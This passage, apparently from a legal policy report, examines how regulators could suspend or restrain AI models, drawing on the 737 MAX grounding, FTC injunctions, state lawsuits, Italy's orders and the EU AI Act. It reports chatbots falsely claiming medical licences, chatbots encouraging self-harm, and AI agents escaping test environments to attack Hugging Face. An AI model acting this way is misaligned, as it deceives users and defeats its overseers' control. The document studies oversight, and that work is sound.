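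The FAA grounded the 737 MAX under 49 U.S.C. § 46105(c). If the FAA Administrator is "of the opinion" that a safety emergency in air commerce needs immediate action, the Administrator can issue orders at once, "with or without notice" and without following the usual federal procedures. The Administrator must then immediately begin a proceeding about the emergency. The subsection sets no time limit on the orders, whereas EPA's emergency orders can end under a 90-day limit.

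The FAA's emergency order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), shows how little evidence the agency needed to ground the 737 MAX. New information from the Ethiopian wreckage about the plane's configuration after take-off, together with refined satellite tracking of its path, showed "some similarities" to the Lion Air crash. Officials thought these warranted investigating "the possibility of a shared cause", but they did not identify a cause, and the order does not mention MCAS or any other software.

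A possible shared cause was enough to ground the fleet because every 737 MAX has nearly the same design. The same reasoning applies closely to hosted AI models, since one set of weights may answer millions of people. If the same version of a model did similar damage in two unrelated places, an official could reasonably suspect a fault that every user was exposed to. The reasoning is weaker where the harm depends on what a particular user was trying to do.

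The order was addressed to the planes' operators. It barred American airlines from flying the 737 MAX anywhere and everyone else from flying it in the United States. Planes already in the air could finish their flights, and the FAA could permit flights without passengers for repairs or storage. An airline that disobeyed risked losing its operating certificate. Anyone with a substantial interest had 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

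The FAA lifted the order on 18 November 2020, after 20 months. American planes could fly again only after changes required by a new directive, which took effect on publication two days later. The FAA had publicly proposed that directive in August 2020, almost 17 months after the grounding, according to the notice lifting the order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020). The FAA could issue its order in a day on slim evidence, but it could not let the planes fly again until it had a fix it was prepared to certify. An agency that shut down an AI model without a test for the repaired version might have the same difficulty, with less certification experience to draw on.

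Regulators had tried milder measures before each of these stops. Cruise had halved its fleet, pilots had received new instructions, and Waymo had updated its software. Anthropic's new classifier in June 2026 was a similar repair. The Waymo case is a reason to keep monitoring after a company has fixed the known failure.

### What would an official suspend?

The DMV could stop Cruise and Waymo by withdrawing part of the permission they needed to operate. A general-purpose AI model needs no such permission in the United States, and the federal framework for reviewing new models is voluntary, so officials have no approval to suspend.

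Congress can give officials a power to act quickly that doesn't depend on a permit. Mine inspectors have such a power, and the FAA gets its emergency power directly from statute. The U.S. Code's *Emergency authority* section similarly lets the Secretary of Transportation immediately restrict a railway practice that causes an emergency involving a hazard of death or injury. But these statutes cover particular industries. Without a permit or a similar statute, an official has to find something else to withdraw.

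In June 2026, the Commerce Department created a licence requirement and applied it to Anthropic at the same time. This had much the same effect as a suspension, but only for exports.

Officials could also act through companies that do need permission to operate. The FAA could probably forbid airlines to rely on a faulty model in planning flights, and the DMV could suspend a robotaxi company whose cars ran on one. Bank and hospital regulators might put similar pressure on the institutions they supervise. These orders could quickly remove a model from the places where its errors would do the most physical damage. They would not stop the strangers in Example A from using a hosted model to attack computers, because attackers hold no licence. The companion chatbot in Example B could also keep talking to its users.

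Data centres often need permits for construction or for the exhaust from backup generators. An official could suspend a permit if the operator broke its conditions, but using an air-quality permit to stop a chatbot would look like a pretext.

Permit control works well for cars partly because they have to use public roads, where police can see a driverless car operating without a permit and, in California, impound it. In Example C, thousands of people have already downloaded an open-weight model. Even if the developer had needed a permit and lost it, people could still run their copies at home, where police would not see them.

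### Do permits cost more than they save?

Permits delay good products as well as bad ones. California kept driverless heavy trucks off its roads until the April 2026 rules, while Aurora was already running self-driving trucks in Texas. Under the new rules, a company must test for 500,000 miles with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one before it can deploy a heavy truck commercially. Lighter vehicles need 50,000 miles at each stage, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). About 40,000 Americans die on the roads each year, so if driverless vehicles turn out to be much safer than human drivers, more people will die because of the delay, though they will be harder to identify than a pedestrian hit by a robotaxi.

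The delay in allowing autonomous trucks in California doesn't show the effect of permit requirements alone. FreightWaves' *California’s long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end* attributes the delay partly to opposition from labour unions. California had also banned the trucks outright, so no company could apply for a permit. But AI developers release new models and updates far more often than truck makers release new trucks, so months of testing for each version would burden them more.

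Most of this delay comes from the conditions for getting a permit, and a legislature could adopt the power to suspend without them. A developer might only have to register a model before releasing it, and could then operate it until an agency found a defined hazard. This would delay releases much less, but the agency would know less about the model when something went wrong. Even with a full permit system, the DMV was slow to learn what Cruise's car had done.

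A suspension power also gives officials leverage, even if they seldom use the power. A robotaxi company that contests a restriction in California gets a hearing before the DMV's director or someone the director appoints, and stays restricted while it waits. That may be tolerable for cars in construction zones, but for a chatbot, the same procedure would let an agency stop its text and then judge its own decision, without the prompt court review that *Freedman v. Maryland* required for film censorship.

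## Court injunctions sought by the FTC and the states

Officials can ask a judge for an injunction even when there is no permit to suspend. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the state attorneys general do this routinely under laws against unfair and deceptive business practices. These laws cover nearly every kind of company, whether or not its product is an "article" or is intended to treat disease. The Institute for Law & AI counted the FTC's consumer-protection powers among the more promising existing ways to oversee the most capable models.

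### Section 13(b) and unfair practices

The FTC can itself order a company to stop an unlawful practice, but the procedure is slow. The agency issues a complaint, waits at least 30 days and then holds a trial before an administrative law judge. A final order normally takes effect 60 days after the company receives it.

Section 13(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which Congress added in 1973, lets the FTC ask a federal district court for an injunction. The FTC needs reason to believe that a company "is violating, or is about to violate" a law it enforces, and that stopping the conduct would serve the public. The judge can grant a temporary restraining order, a preliminary injunction or, "in proper cases", a permanent one. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the section does not let judges order refunds, but it left intact their power to stop the conduct.

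The statute applies to a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, so the FTC can lose if it sues after the conduct has ended. In *FTC v. Shire ViroPharma* (2019), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia dismissed a suit over conduct that had ended about five years earlier. An AI company that repaired its filters before the hearing would argue that it was no longer violating the law. The FTC would then have to show that another failure was coming, perhaps by presenting a record of repeated bypasses of the filters.

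Under the act, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. A small loss to a great many people can be substantial, but under the FTC's 1980 policy statement emotional harm alone ordinarily is not enough. The FTC can also act against deception, which is often easier to prove because the agency only has to show a misleading claim that matters to customers. For example, it could test a company's advertised claim that its chatbot is safe for teenagers.

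The act also reaches some companies whose customers do the damage. Neovi's website Qchex let people create and send cheques by typing in bank details, and fraudsters used it to draw on strangers' accounts. Neovi blamed the fraudsters, but in *FTC v. Neovi* (2010) the federal appeals court in San Francisco held that the company had also caused the injury, because it had built the tool without properly checking that users controlled the accounts. An AI provider whose model writes attack code for strangers would be compared to Neovi. Its best answer is that Neovi could have verified accounts, whereas no developer yet knows how to build a capable model that nobody can trick.

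The FTC has no general authority over banks, most nonprofits, or telephone companies acting as common carriers. A university that published a dangerous open-weight model would probably fall outside its authority.

### What the judge has to find

An applicant for a preliminary injunction in federal court ordinarily has to meet a four-part test, which the Supreme Court restated in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). The applicant must be likely to win the case and likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction. The balance of hardships must favour the applicant, and the injunction must serve the public interest.

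Courts had often applied a looser test when a government agency sought an injunction, but the Supreme Court limited that practice in *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024). The National Labor Relations Board had asked a judge to make Starbucks rehire workers in Memphis, and the lower courts had considered little more than whether the Board had reasonable cause to think the company had broken the law. The Supreme Court held that judges must apply all four parts of the ordinary test unless Congress has clearly said otherwise.

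Whether section 13(b) contains such an instruction is arguable. It requires the judge to weigh the equities and consider "the Commission's likelihood of ultimate success", and does not mention irreparable harm, which many courts have presumed in FTC cases. But that wording governs injunctions that hold things in place during the FTC's own administrative case. Most consumer cases rely on the separate clause about permanent injunctions, which sets no test, and *Starbucks* gives a defendant a better argument there. A cautious FTC lawyer would now bring evidence of irreparable harm in either case. State courts follow their own rules, and some of them favour the government.

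| Who is asking | What the court looks for at the start of a case |
|---|---|
| An ordinary litigant in federal court | All four parts of the *Winter* test |
| The FTC under section 13(b) | Likely success, weighed against the equities; irreparable harm often presumed, though *Starbucks* puts this in doubt |
| California, under a statute that provides for injunctions | A reasonable probability of winning, after which the court presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant |
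| Pennsylvania, where a statute forbids the conduct | The same steps as in other injunction cases, but the violation itself counts as irreparable harm |

To get a temporary restraining order without notice, the FTC must give a federal judge sworn facts showing that immediate and irreparable injury would occur before the other side could be heard. The order lasts at most 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period.

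### A hosting company shut down in a day

In June 2009 the FTC used this route against Pricewert, which traded as 3FN and rented out servers in California. The FTC alleged that the company knowingly hosted criminals, including the operators of botnets (networks of hijacked computers). A federal judge signed a temporary restraining order on 2 June, about a day after the FTC sued. The order also required the data centres and internet carriers that served 3FN to cut it off. A preliminary injunction followed on 15 June and a permanent order in spring 2010.

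The 3FN case is the closest FTC precedent for switching off a hosted AI service. The harm was to computers, customers caused most of it, and the judge could stop it through companies that had done nothing wrong. Some customers with lawful websites also lost their servers. But the FTC had already gathered evidence from NASA investigators and outside researchers, and it had records of 3FN's staff helping the criminals. No one defended the company at the first stage. A large AI developer would have lawyers in court the same day, and the judge would very likely want to hear them before cutting off millions of users.

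### Orders to delete a model

The FTC has also made companies destroy models. Everalbum ran Ever, a photo-storage app, and used customers' pictures to train facial-recognition software that it sold to businesses. The FTC alleged that the company had misled people about face recognition and had kept the photos of customers who closed their accounts. Under a settlement the FTC announced in January 2021, Everalbum had to delete the photos, as well as the models and algorithms it had developed with them.

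Deletion fits a case where the company should never have had the training data. It is much harder to justify for a model that a company trained lawfully but that turned out to help hackers. Deletion also comes late. Everalbum had closed the Ever app months before the settlement, and a judge would be reluctant to order anything so permanent at the start of a contested case, when switching the model off would protect the public just as well. Deletion also doesn't affect copies of the weights that other people hold, and the developer can train a similar model again from data it is entitled to use.

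### The FTC's inquiry into companion chatbots

On 11 September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for a study but does not let it make a company change its product. The answers can lead to a lawsuit.

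Other decisions suggest that the FTC has become more reluctant to restrain AI tools. In December 2025 it cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, a writing assistant that could generate fake customer reviews, saying the order burdened AI innovation without enough evidence of a violation. Like the CPSC, the FTC has answered more directly to the White House since the Supreme Court's June ruling. States, whose attorneys general do not report to the President, brought most of the prominent court cases over chatbots in 2026.

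### Kentucky and Pennsylvania against Character.AI

Kentucky sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion service Character.AI, in January 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026), the state alleges that the company exposed minors to harm in breach of state consumer law. Kentucky asked the court to order the company to change its practices and pay money. The state's consumer-protection act lets the attorney general seek a restraining order as soon as there is reason to believe a company is breaking the law, but the suit looks like an ordinary enforcement case. It was still open in May.

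After lawsuits by families and pressure from legislators, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters. It made this change in November 2025, before Kentucky sued, which would have made it harder for a judge to find that the remaining danger to children was immediate.

A defendant can ask the court to dismiss the case, as TikTok did after Kentucky brought a similar suit against it in October 2024. TikTok argued that the court lacked jurisdiction and that the First Amendment and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from liability for what their users post, barred the suit. Massachusetts has since defeated the Section 230 defence in a suit about Instagram. The state's highest court held in April that the law did not apply because the alleged harm came from the platform's design and not from what people published on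 it, according to Mealey's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026). A chatbot company has an even weaker claim to that defence, since its own model writes the replies.

Pennsylvania avoided most of these arguments by using a narrower law. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), filed on 1 May, describes how a state investigator in Harrisburg opened a Character.AI account, searched for "psychiatry" and talked to a character called Emilie, whose profile called her a doctor of psychiatry. When the investigator mentioned feeling sad and tired, Emilie suggested that the investigator might have depression, claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania and gave a false licence number. Users had had about 45,500 interactions with the character by mid-April.

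The state's Medical Practice Act forbids unlicensed people to practise medicine or present themselves as doctors. The state does not have to show that anyone was hurt, and a court that finds a violation "shall enjoin" the offender. That leaves a judge far less room to weigh benefits than the FTC's unfairness test does.

Pennsylvania's petition asks for an order to cease and desist from unlawful medical practice. The Shapiro Administration also announced that it was seeking a preliminary injunction, which normally requires a separate application. Pennsylvania's is the only one of the three main state suits in which officials publicly announced a request for early relief. The case was still undecided in June.

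Character Technologies replied that users create the characters, which are fictional, and that every chat carries a disclaimer. In *Health Chatbot Disputes Spark Questions Of Oversight*, Payne (2026) quotes Randi Seigel, a health lawyer, on the new question of how far a developer must police what its users build. The company's position is stronger than it would be if its own staff had written Emilie. But its model, not the user who created the character, made up the licence number in answer to the investigator's question.

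An injunction here would stop a chatbot from claiming to be a doctor and leave the rest of the service running, but it would bind only Character.AI. About five weeks after Pennsylvania sued the company, White (2026, *As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI*) tested other services. Characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI all gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers when prompted, while ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not. Pennsylvania would have to sue each of the five separately, or hope that a ruling against Character.AI deterred them.

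### California and eight other states against OpenAI

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in San Francisco on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public-nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers a whole community. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices he calls unsafe, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The complaint's title lists neither a restraining order nor a preliminary injunction.

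Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and misled the public about its precautions. According to the complaint, the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that every major AI laboratory has run into the same problem and that the state was singling out OpenAI. The case was less than three weeks old in early December, so it had not settled anything yet.

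Bonta's complaint is mostly about models the public could not use. He accepts that OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases, but objects that it omits or removes them during experiments. An order on those terms could change how OpenAI tests its models without changing ChatGPT. Public nuisance suits can also take many years, as with the one Santa Clara County began over lead paint in 2000, which the paint companies settled in 2019.

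On 14 October eight other states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) filed separate suits against OpenAI under their consumer-protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and encourages some users to harm themselves or others. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages. Some also want the courts to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can show that they are aligned with human values.

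A judge would struggle to write an order requiring a model to be "aligned with human values". An injunction must specify what the company has to do clearly enough that the court can punish it for disobeying. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), the federal appeals court in Atlanta threw out an FTC order that required a laboratory to adopt a reasonable data-security programme, because the order did not prohibit any specific act. Alignment with human values is a vaguer standard still, and researchers have no agreed test for it. An order to block a particular jailbreak, or to end conversations in which a user describes a suicide plan, would be much easier to enforce.

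The product may also change during the case. OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. The Associated Press's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that the states' allegations may all predate that version, but that the group Common Sense Media found some of the new protections did not work as intended. Preliminary injunctions protect people from future harm, so the states would need recent transcripts.

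### A jailbroken model and a companion chatbot

Both examples easily pass the first of the five questions. A business that offers a hosted general-purpose model is selling a service, and so is one that offers a companion chatbot on a phone or in a toy.

Example A, the hosted model that strangers use to attack computers, is a plausible unfairness case. Businesses and individuals lose money and data, and they can't avoid the injury by declining to use the model, because they are not its users. The benefits test is the obstacle, because the model is valuable to its ordinary users. The FTC would therefore do better to ask for a fix to the bypass, or for the model's hacking abilities to be switched off, than for a shutdown. Unlike export law, such an order would protect people from American attackers as well as foreign ones.

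The FTC would also have to prove its case to a judge. If the Commerce Department had needed a judge's approval for its June order, it would have had to produce its evidence against Fable 5, and government testers would probably have had to respond under oath to Anthropic's comparison of the model with others. The process would have been slower, but the public would know more about whether the order was justified.

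Example B, the companion that encourages self-harm, fits better. Suicide and self-injury are substantial injuries, a distressed 14-year-old cannot be expected to avoid them by choosing another product, and the maker's claims about safety may also be deceptive. The FTC or a state could use the same legal theory against the toy and the app, which product-safety law treats very differently. Free-speech objections remain, and no appeals court has resolved them. According to Engadget's *Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI over chatbots that pretend to be licensed doctors*, Character.AI and Google have settled the Florida case in which Judge Conway declined to call a chatbot's output speech. An order requiring age checks and a proper response to suicidal messages would raise fewer free-speech objections than one closing the service.

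### Evidence, delay and federal preemption

The 3FN case shows that a judge can act within a day of filing. Most of the delay comes before filing, while the government investigates. Bonta sued about four months after the attack on Hugging Face and two months after his office announced an investigation, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). In the complaint, he accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public material. A company can do that for a while because the state has to go to court to enforce a subpoena. Without the company's records, the state may be unable to show that a danger is immediate.

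A case against a well-funded defendant can last for years after filing. Dozens of states sued Meta in October 2023 over the harm its apps did to young people, and Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with new child-safety measures in August 2026. Children used Instagram throughout the case. But an independent judge gives a company some protection during that time, since it can appeal to someone who did not start the case, and the court process comes closer to what *Freedman v. Maryland* required of film censors.

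The federal government is also trying to limit the states. President Trump's executive order of December 2025, which also gave the FCC its task on AI disclosure, told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It told the FTC to explain when its own statute overrides state rules that make models alter truthful answers. A President cannot cancel state laws by decree, although Payne describes the order as overriding state regulation. Congress can override them, but it dropped a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in July 2025. A new provision came up that autumn in the annual defence bill, and Congress left it out after attorneys general from 36 states wrote to oppose it, arguing that they needed to use "existing laws" against AI harms (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025)).

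The suits against Character.AI and OpenAI mostly rely on general laws. Pennsylvania's licensing rule applies to anyone who poses as a doctor, and California's nuisance statute predates computers. A federal statute aimed only at state AI laws might not affect either suit. But a statute that barred states from regulating how companies develop or test models could end most of California's case, even though Bonta brought it under a general law.

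## Orders against chatbots outside the United States

In March 2023, ten days after a data leak, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, took ChatGPT offline in Italy. This is the earliest clear case of a government stopping a general-purpose chatbot that the public was already using. The Garante acted without going to court, whereas California can restrain OpenAI only if a judge agrees.

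### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 ChatGPT leaked data about users' conversations and subscribers' payments, according to the Italian news agency AGI's *“Raccolta illecita di dati”, dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). On 30 March the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy while it investigated. Besides the leak, the reasons were that ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people and had no age check, although OpenAI offered it only to users over 13, according to Garante Privacy's *provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), the decision that closed the case. The Garante also saw no legal basis for collecting personal data in bulk to train the model.

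The order took effect when OpenAI received it and gave the company 20 days to report what it had done, according to a summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory. OpenAI blocked users in Italy. The Garante had formally restricted only the use of data, but a chatbot cannot answer people without processing what they type, so the restriction amounted to a shutdown. OpenAI could limit its block to one country because an internet connection usually reveals a visitor's location. It usually does not reveal their nationality, which is why Anthropic could not limit its block in the same way in June 2026.

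The Garante's president signed the order alone. Its internal rules allow this when a matter is too urgent to convene the four-member board, which ratified the order on 8 April, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). The lawyer Carlo Blengino objected on an Italian mailing list that April that the order never explained the urgency. He had a point, because most of the alleged faults had existed since ChatGPT's launch four months earlier.

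On 11 April the Garante offered to suspend the limit if OpenAI made certain changes by the end of the month (Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT*). OpenAI had to explain how it used people's data, let users and non-users object to that use or have errors about them corrected or deleted, and ask Italian users their age. It had until the end of September to add a proper age-verification system. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, four weeks after the block.

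The investigation took another year and a half. In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine and ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI appealed, calling the fine disproportionate at nearly 20 times its Italian revenue for the period. A court in Rome reportedly annulled it in March 2026, almost three years after ChatGPT came back. A company that obeys a short emergency order may win its case too late for the ruling to affect the shutdown.

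### The power to stop data processing

The Garante relied on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies to almost any handling of information about identifiable people. Article 58(2)(f) lets a national authority impose a temporary or permanent limit on processing, including a ban. A company that ignores the limit risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The authority does not have to show that anyone is about to be hurt, and the Garante imposed a provisional limit on the basis of suspected breaches.

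If a company has its main European establishment in one EU country, that country's data protection authority leads the case and the others must work through it. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU in March 2023, so the Garante could act by itself. OpenAI has since set up in Ireland, and the Garante sent its file to the Irish Data Protection Commission.

Under the urgency procedure in Article 66 of the GDPR, a national authority other than the lead authority may adopt provisional measures at once in exceptional circumstances, but only on its own territory and for no more than three months. It can then ask the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, for an urgent decision that binds the lead authority. The Board has two weeks to adopt one.

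The Garante used Article 66 against TikTok in January 2021, after a ten-year-old girl in Palermo died, apparently while imitating a video challenge. It barred TikTok from processing the data of Italian users whose age the company could not establish, and TikTok then made all its Italian users re-enter their birth dates. Norway, which applies the GDPR although it is outside the EU, used the procedure in July 2023 to stop Meta from targeting advertisements based on people's behaviour. That October the Board extended the ban across Europe.

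If Italy wanted to stop ChatGPT today, it would probably have to use Article 66 and justify the urgency, which it did not do convincingly in 2023. The lead authority has its own fast route. In August 2024 the Irish commission asked the High Court in Dublin to stop X, the social network, from training its Grok chatbot on Europeans' posts. Within days X agreed to suspend the practice, though Grok kept running.

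### What privacy law can and cannot stop

Regulators first acted against ChatGPT under a privacy law because that law applied as soon as the first European signed up. The EU's AI Act was still a bill in March 2023. Product-safety officials would have had to argue about whether a chatbot was a product, as American officials still do, and medical regulators about what OpenAI intended it to be used for. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, only had to show that OpenAI handled personal data, which nobody could dispute.

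But the fixes concerned data. OpenAI changed its notices, forms and age questions, and these changes did not make the model less able to help a criminal. In Example A, where strangers use a hosted model to attack computers, the provider might process every attacker's prompts lawfully. An authority could look for a breach in how the provider secures personal data, but that would be an indirect way to deal with hacking. A model that explains how to make a poison might involve no personal data except the user's own. The GDPR does not apply to people who run an open-weight model at home for private purposes, because it exempts household activity.

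Example B, the companion chatbot that encourages self-harm, fits better, and the Garante has acted in a similar case. On 2 February 2023, eight weeks before the ChatGPT order, it imposed the same kind of limit on Replika, a companion app from the San Francisco company Luka. The Garante was worried about children and emotionally fragile adults, and about sexual replies to users who had said they were minors. Its legal argument was that Luka relied on its contract with each user to justify using their data, and a child cannot make a valid contract in Italy.

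Luka blocked Italian users, and in June 2023 the Garante agreed to suspend the limit if the company met its conditions, including age checks. In May 2025 the Garante announced a €5 million fine and said the age checks were still flawed. The argument about contracts would not have protected a distressed adult who had agreed to the terms.

### DeepSeek and the limits of an order

On 28 January 2025, days after DeepSeek's chatbot became popular around the world, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the Chinese company what data it collected and where it stored them. The next day, the app disappeared from the Italian versions of Apple's and Google's app stores. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, with immediate effect.

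The order against DeepSeek was as fast as the one against ChatGPT but less effective. People who already had the app could still open it, and the chatbot's website reportedly remained available. In June 2025 Italy's competition authority began investigating whether DeepSeek gave users enough warning about false answers, which suggests that the service was still operating in Italy. Italian companies could also still run DeepSeek's open-weight models themselves.

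OpenAI and Luka wanted to keep doing business in Europe. DeepSeek had few assets there for a regulator to seize, so the Garante depended on app stores and could not make the company comply. In South Korea, where DeepSeek was willing to negotiate, it suspended new downloads in February 2025 and resumed them in April. Koreans who had already installed the app could keep using it during the suspension.

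### Grok and sexualised images

In late December 2025, X made it easy for users to have Grok, the chatbot made by X's owner, xAI, edit any picture posted on the network. Many people used the feature to undress women in photographs, and some used it on children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children.

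Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, Malaysia the next day and the Philippines within a week. These governments can order internet providers to block a website before completing an investigation of its owner. The blocks were easy to evade with a virtual private network, and X itself stayed online. X had limited image generation to paying users on 9 January, and on 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people into revealing clothing. All three countries had lifted their blocks by early February, after the company promised safeguards.

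Regulators in Britain and the EU began investigations but left Grok running. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. If a service keeps breaking that law, Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers block it or make payment companies and advertisers withdraw. Ofcom said it could not investigate image-making by the separate Grok app, because the act covers only some kinds of chatbot. It could therefore act against X for spreading an image but not against xAI for making it. The British government promised to close this gap.

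The European Commission ordered X to preserve its documents on Grok and opened formal proceedings on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That law allows interim measures in urgent cases where there is preliminary evidence of a breach and users face serious damage. The Commission did not use them when it opened the case. The Irish Data Protection Commission started an inquiry in February, because a photograph of a recognizable person is personal data. The Garante had already used that reasoning in October 2025 for an emergency order against Clothoff, an app for making fake nudes.

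The three Asian governments moved fastest, but their blocks also cut off Grok's lawful uses. A government that can block a chatbot without much process can also block one that criticizes its ministers. X made its own changes before any European regulator had finished its work, and publicity, app-store pressure and the blocks may all have contributed to them.

The EU's AI Act did not expressly forbid this use of AI at the time. In May 2026 negotiators agreed to add a ban on "nudifier" apps, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, and the ban began to apply on 2 December, eleven months after the images spread.

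### Article 93 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act expressly lets the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, seek the removal of a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many different tasks. According to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), makers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

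A careful case would begin with a request for documents. If the answers are not enough, or the AI Office suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model after consulting a board of member states' representatives, and it can bring in outside experts to run the tests. The European Commission's *Article 92* lists what the office can demand, including access to the model through a programming interface and access to source code. The detailed rules for these evaluations have been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

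The office may then hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the maker of a systemic-risk model offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make its promises binding and close the matter. Under the European Commission's *Article 93* it may otherwise request one of three things, "where necessary and appropriate":

1. steps to comply with the provider's basic duties, such as documentation;
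2. measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk across the EU;
3. restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model.

Only the second measure requires an evaluation, and the dialogue is optional for all three. Under the text alone, the Commission could therefore seek a withdrawal, the most drastic measure, without either. But EU courts require measures to be proportionate and would probably want the kind of evidence an evaluation produces.

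Providers also have a right to be heard, which the act borrows from the EU's general law on unsafe products (Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*). Under that law, *Procedural rights of economic operators* (2019) gives a company at least ten working days to respond, unless urgency makes that impossible. A normal request therefore takes at least two weeks from the first notice, and an urgent one could in principle go out the same day. Article 93 does not require the harm to be imminent and sets no end date for a restriction.

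Under Article 101, a provider that intentionally or negligently ignores a request from the European Commission risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €50 billion in sales, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. But the Commission must first send its preliminary findings and hear the company again, so the fine might come many months after the refusal. Article 93 does not let the Commission order cloud companies or internet providers to cut off the model in the meantime.

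### What the July 2026 amendment added

Article 93 has applied since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general starting date according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. The Digital Omnibus, the amending law that took effect a few days earlier, did not change Article 93. In the copy published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, the amendments skip from Article 77 to Article 95.

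The same amendment created a second route to much the same result. It made the AI Office the only supervisor of AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, which would include ChatGPT and Claude, and of AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. New Articles 75a to 75d give the office powers over these systems that it lacks over the underlying models.

| | Article 93 | Articles 75a to 75d |
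|---|---|---|
| Target | The general-purpose model | The finished system, such as a chatbot |
| Ground | "Necessary and appropriate" | Normally a finding that the operator broke the act or a binding promise |
| Form | A request | An order with a deadline |
| Cost of refusing | A fine of up to 3% of annual turnover or €15 million | Fines, plus payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day |

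A daily payment puts much more pressure on a company during an emergency than a single fine at the end of a long case. The newer route's weakness is that the company must have broken a rule, and few of the act's rules yet apply to ordinary chatbots. The duties for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027. In Example B, the office would probably have to show that the companion manipulated its users or exploited their vulnerabilities harmfully, which the act already prohibits. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on 12 October the Commission published draft rules on access to evidence and time limits for these cases, which it planned to adopt by the end of the year.

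### Has the Commission used Article 93?

By early December 2026 the Commission had not publicly requested that any provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) considered it new for the Commission to publicly raise a recall in connection with specific incidents.

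In those incidents, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models escaped from their test environments. In October the Commission asked both companies for details. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations might open that month or in January, but a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

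The slow start is partly deliberate. The AI Office calls informal talks with providers its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough (European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). The office also has few staff, with 36 in the unit that evaluates models, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

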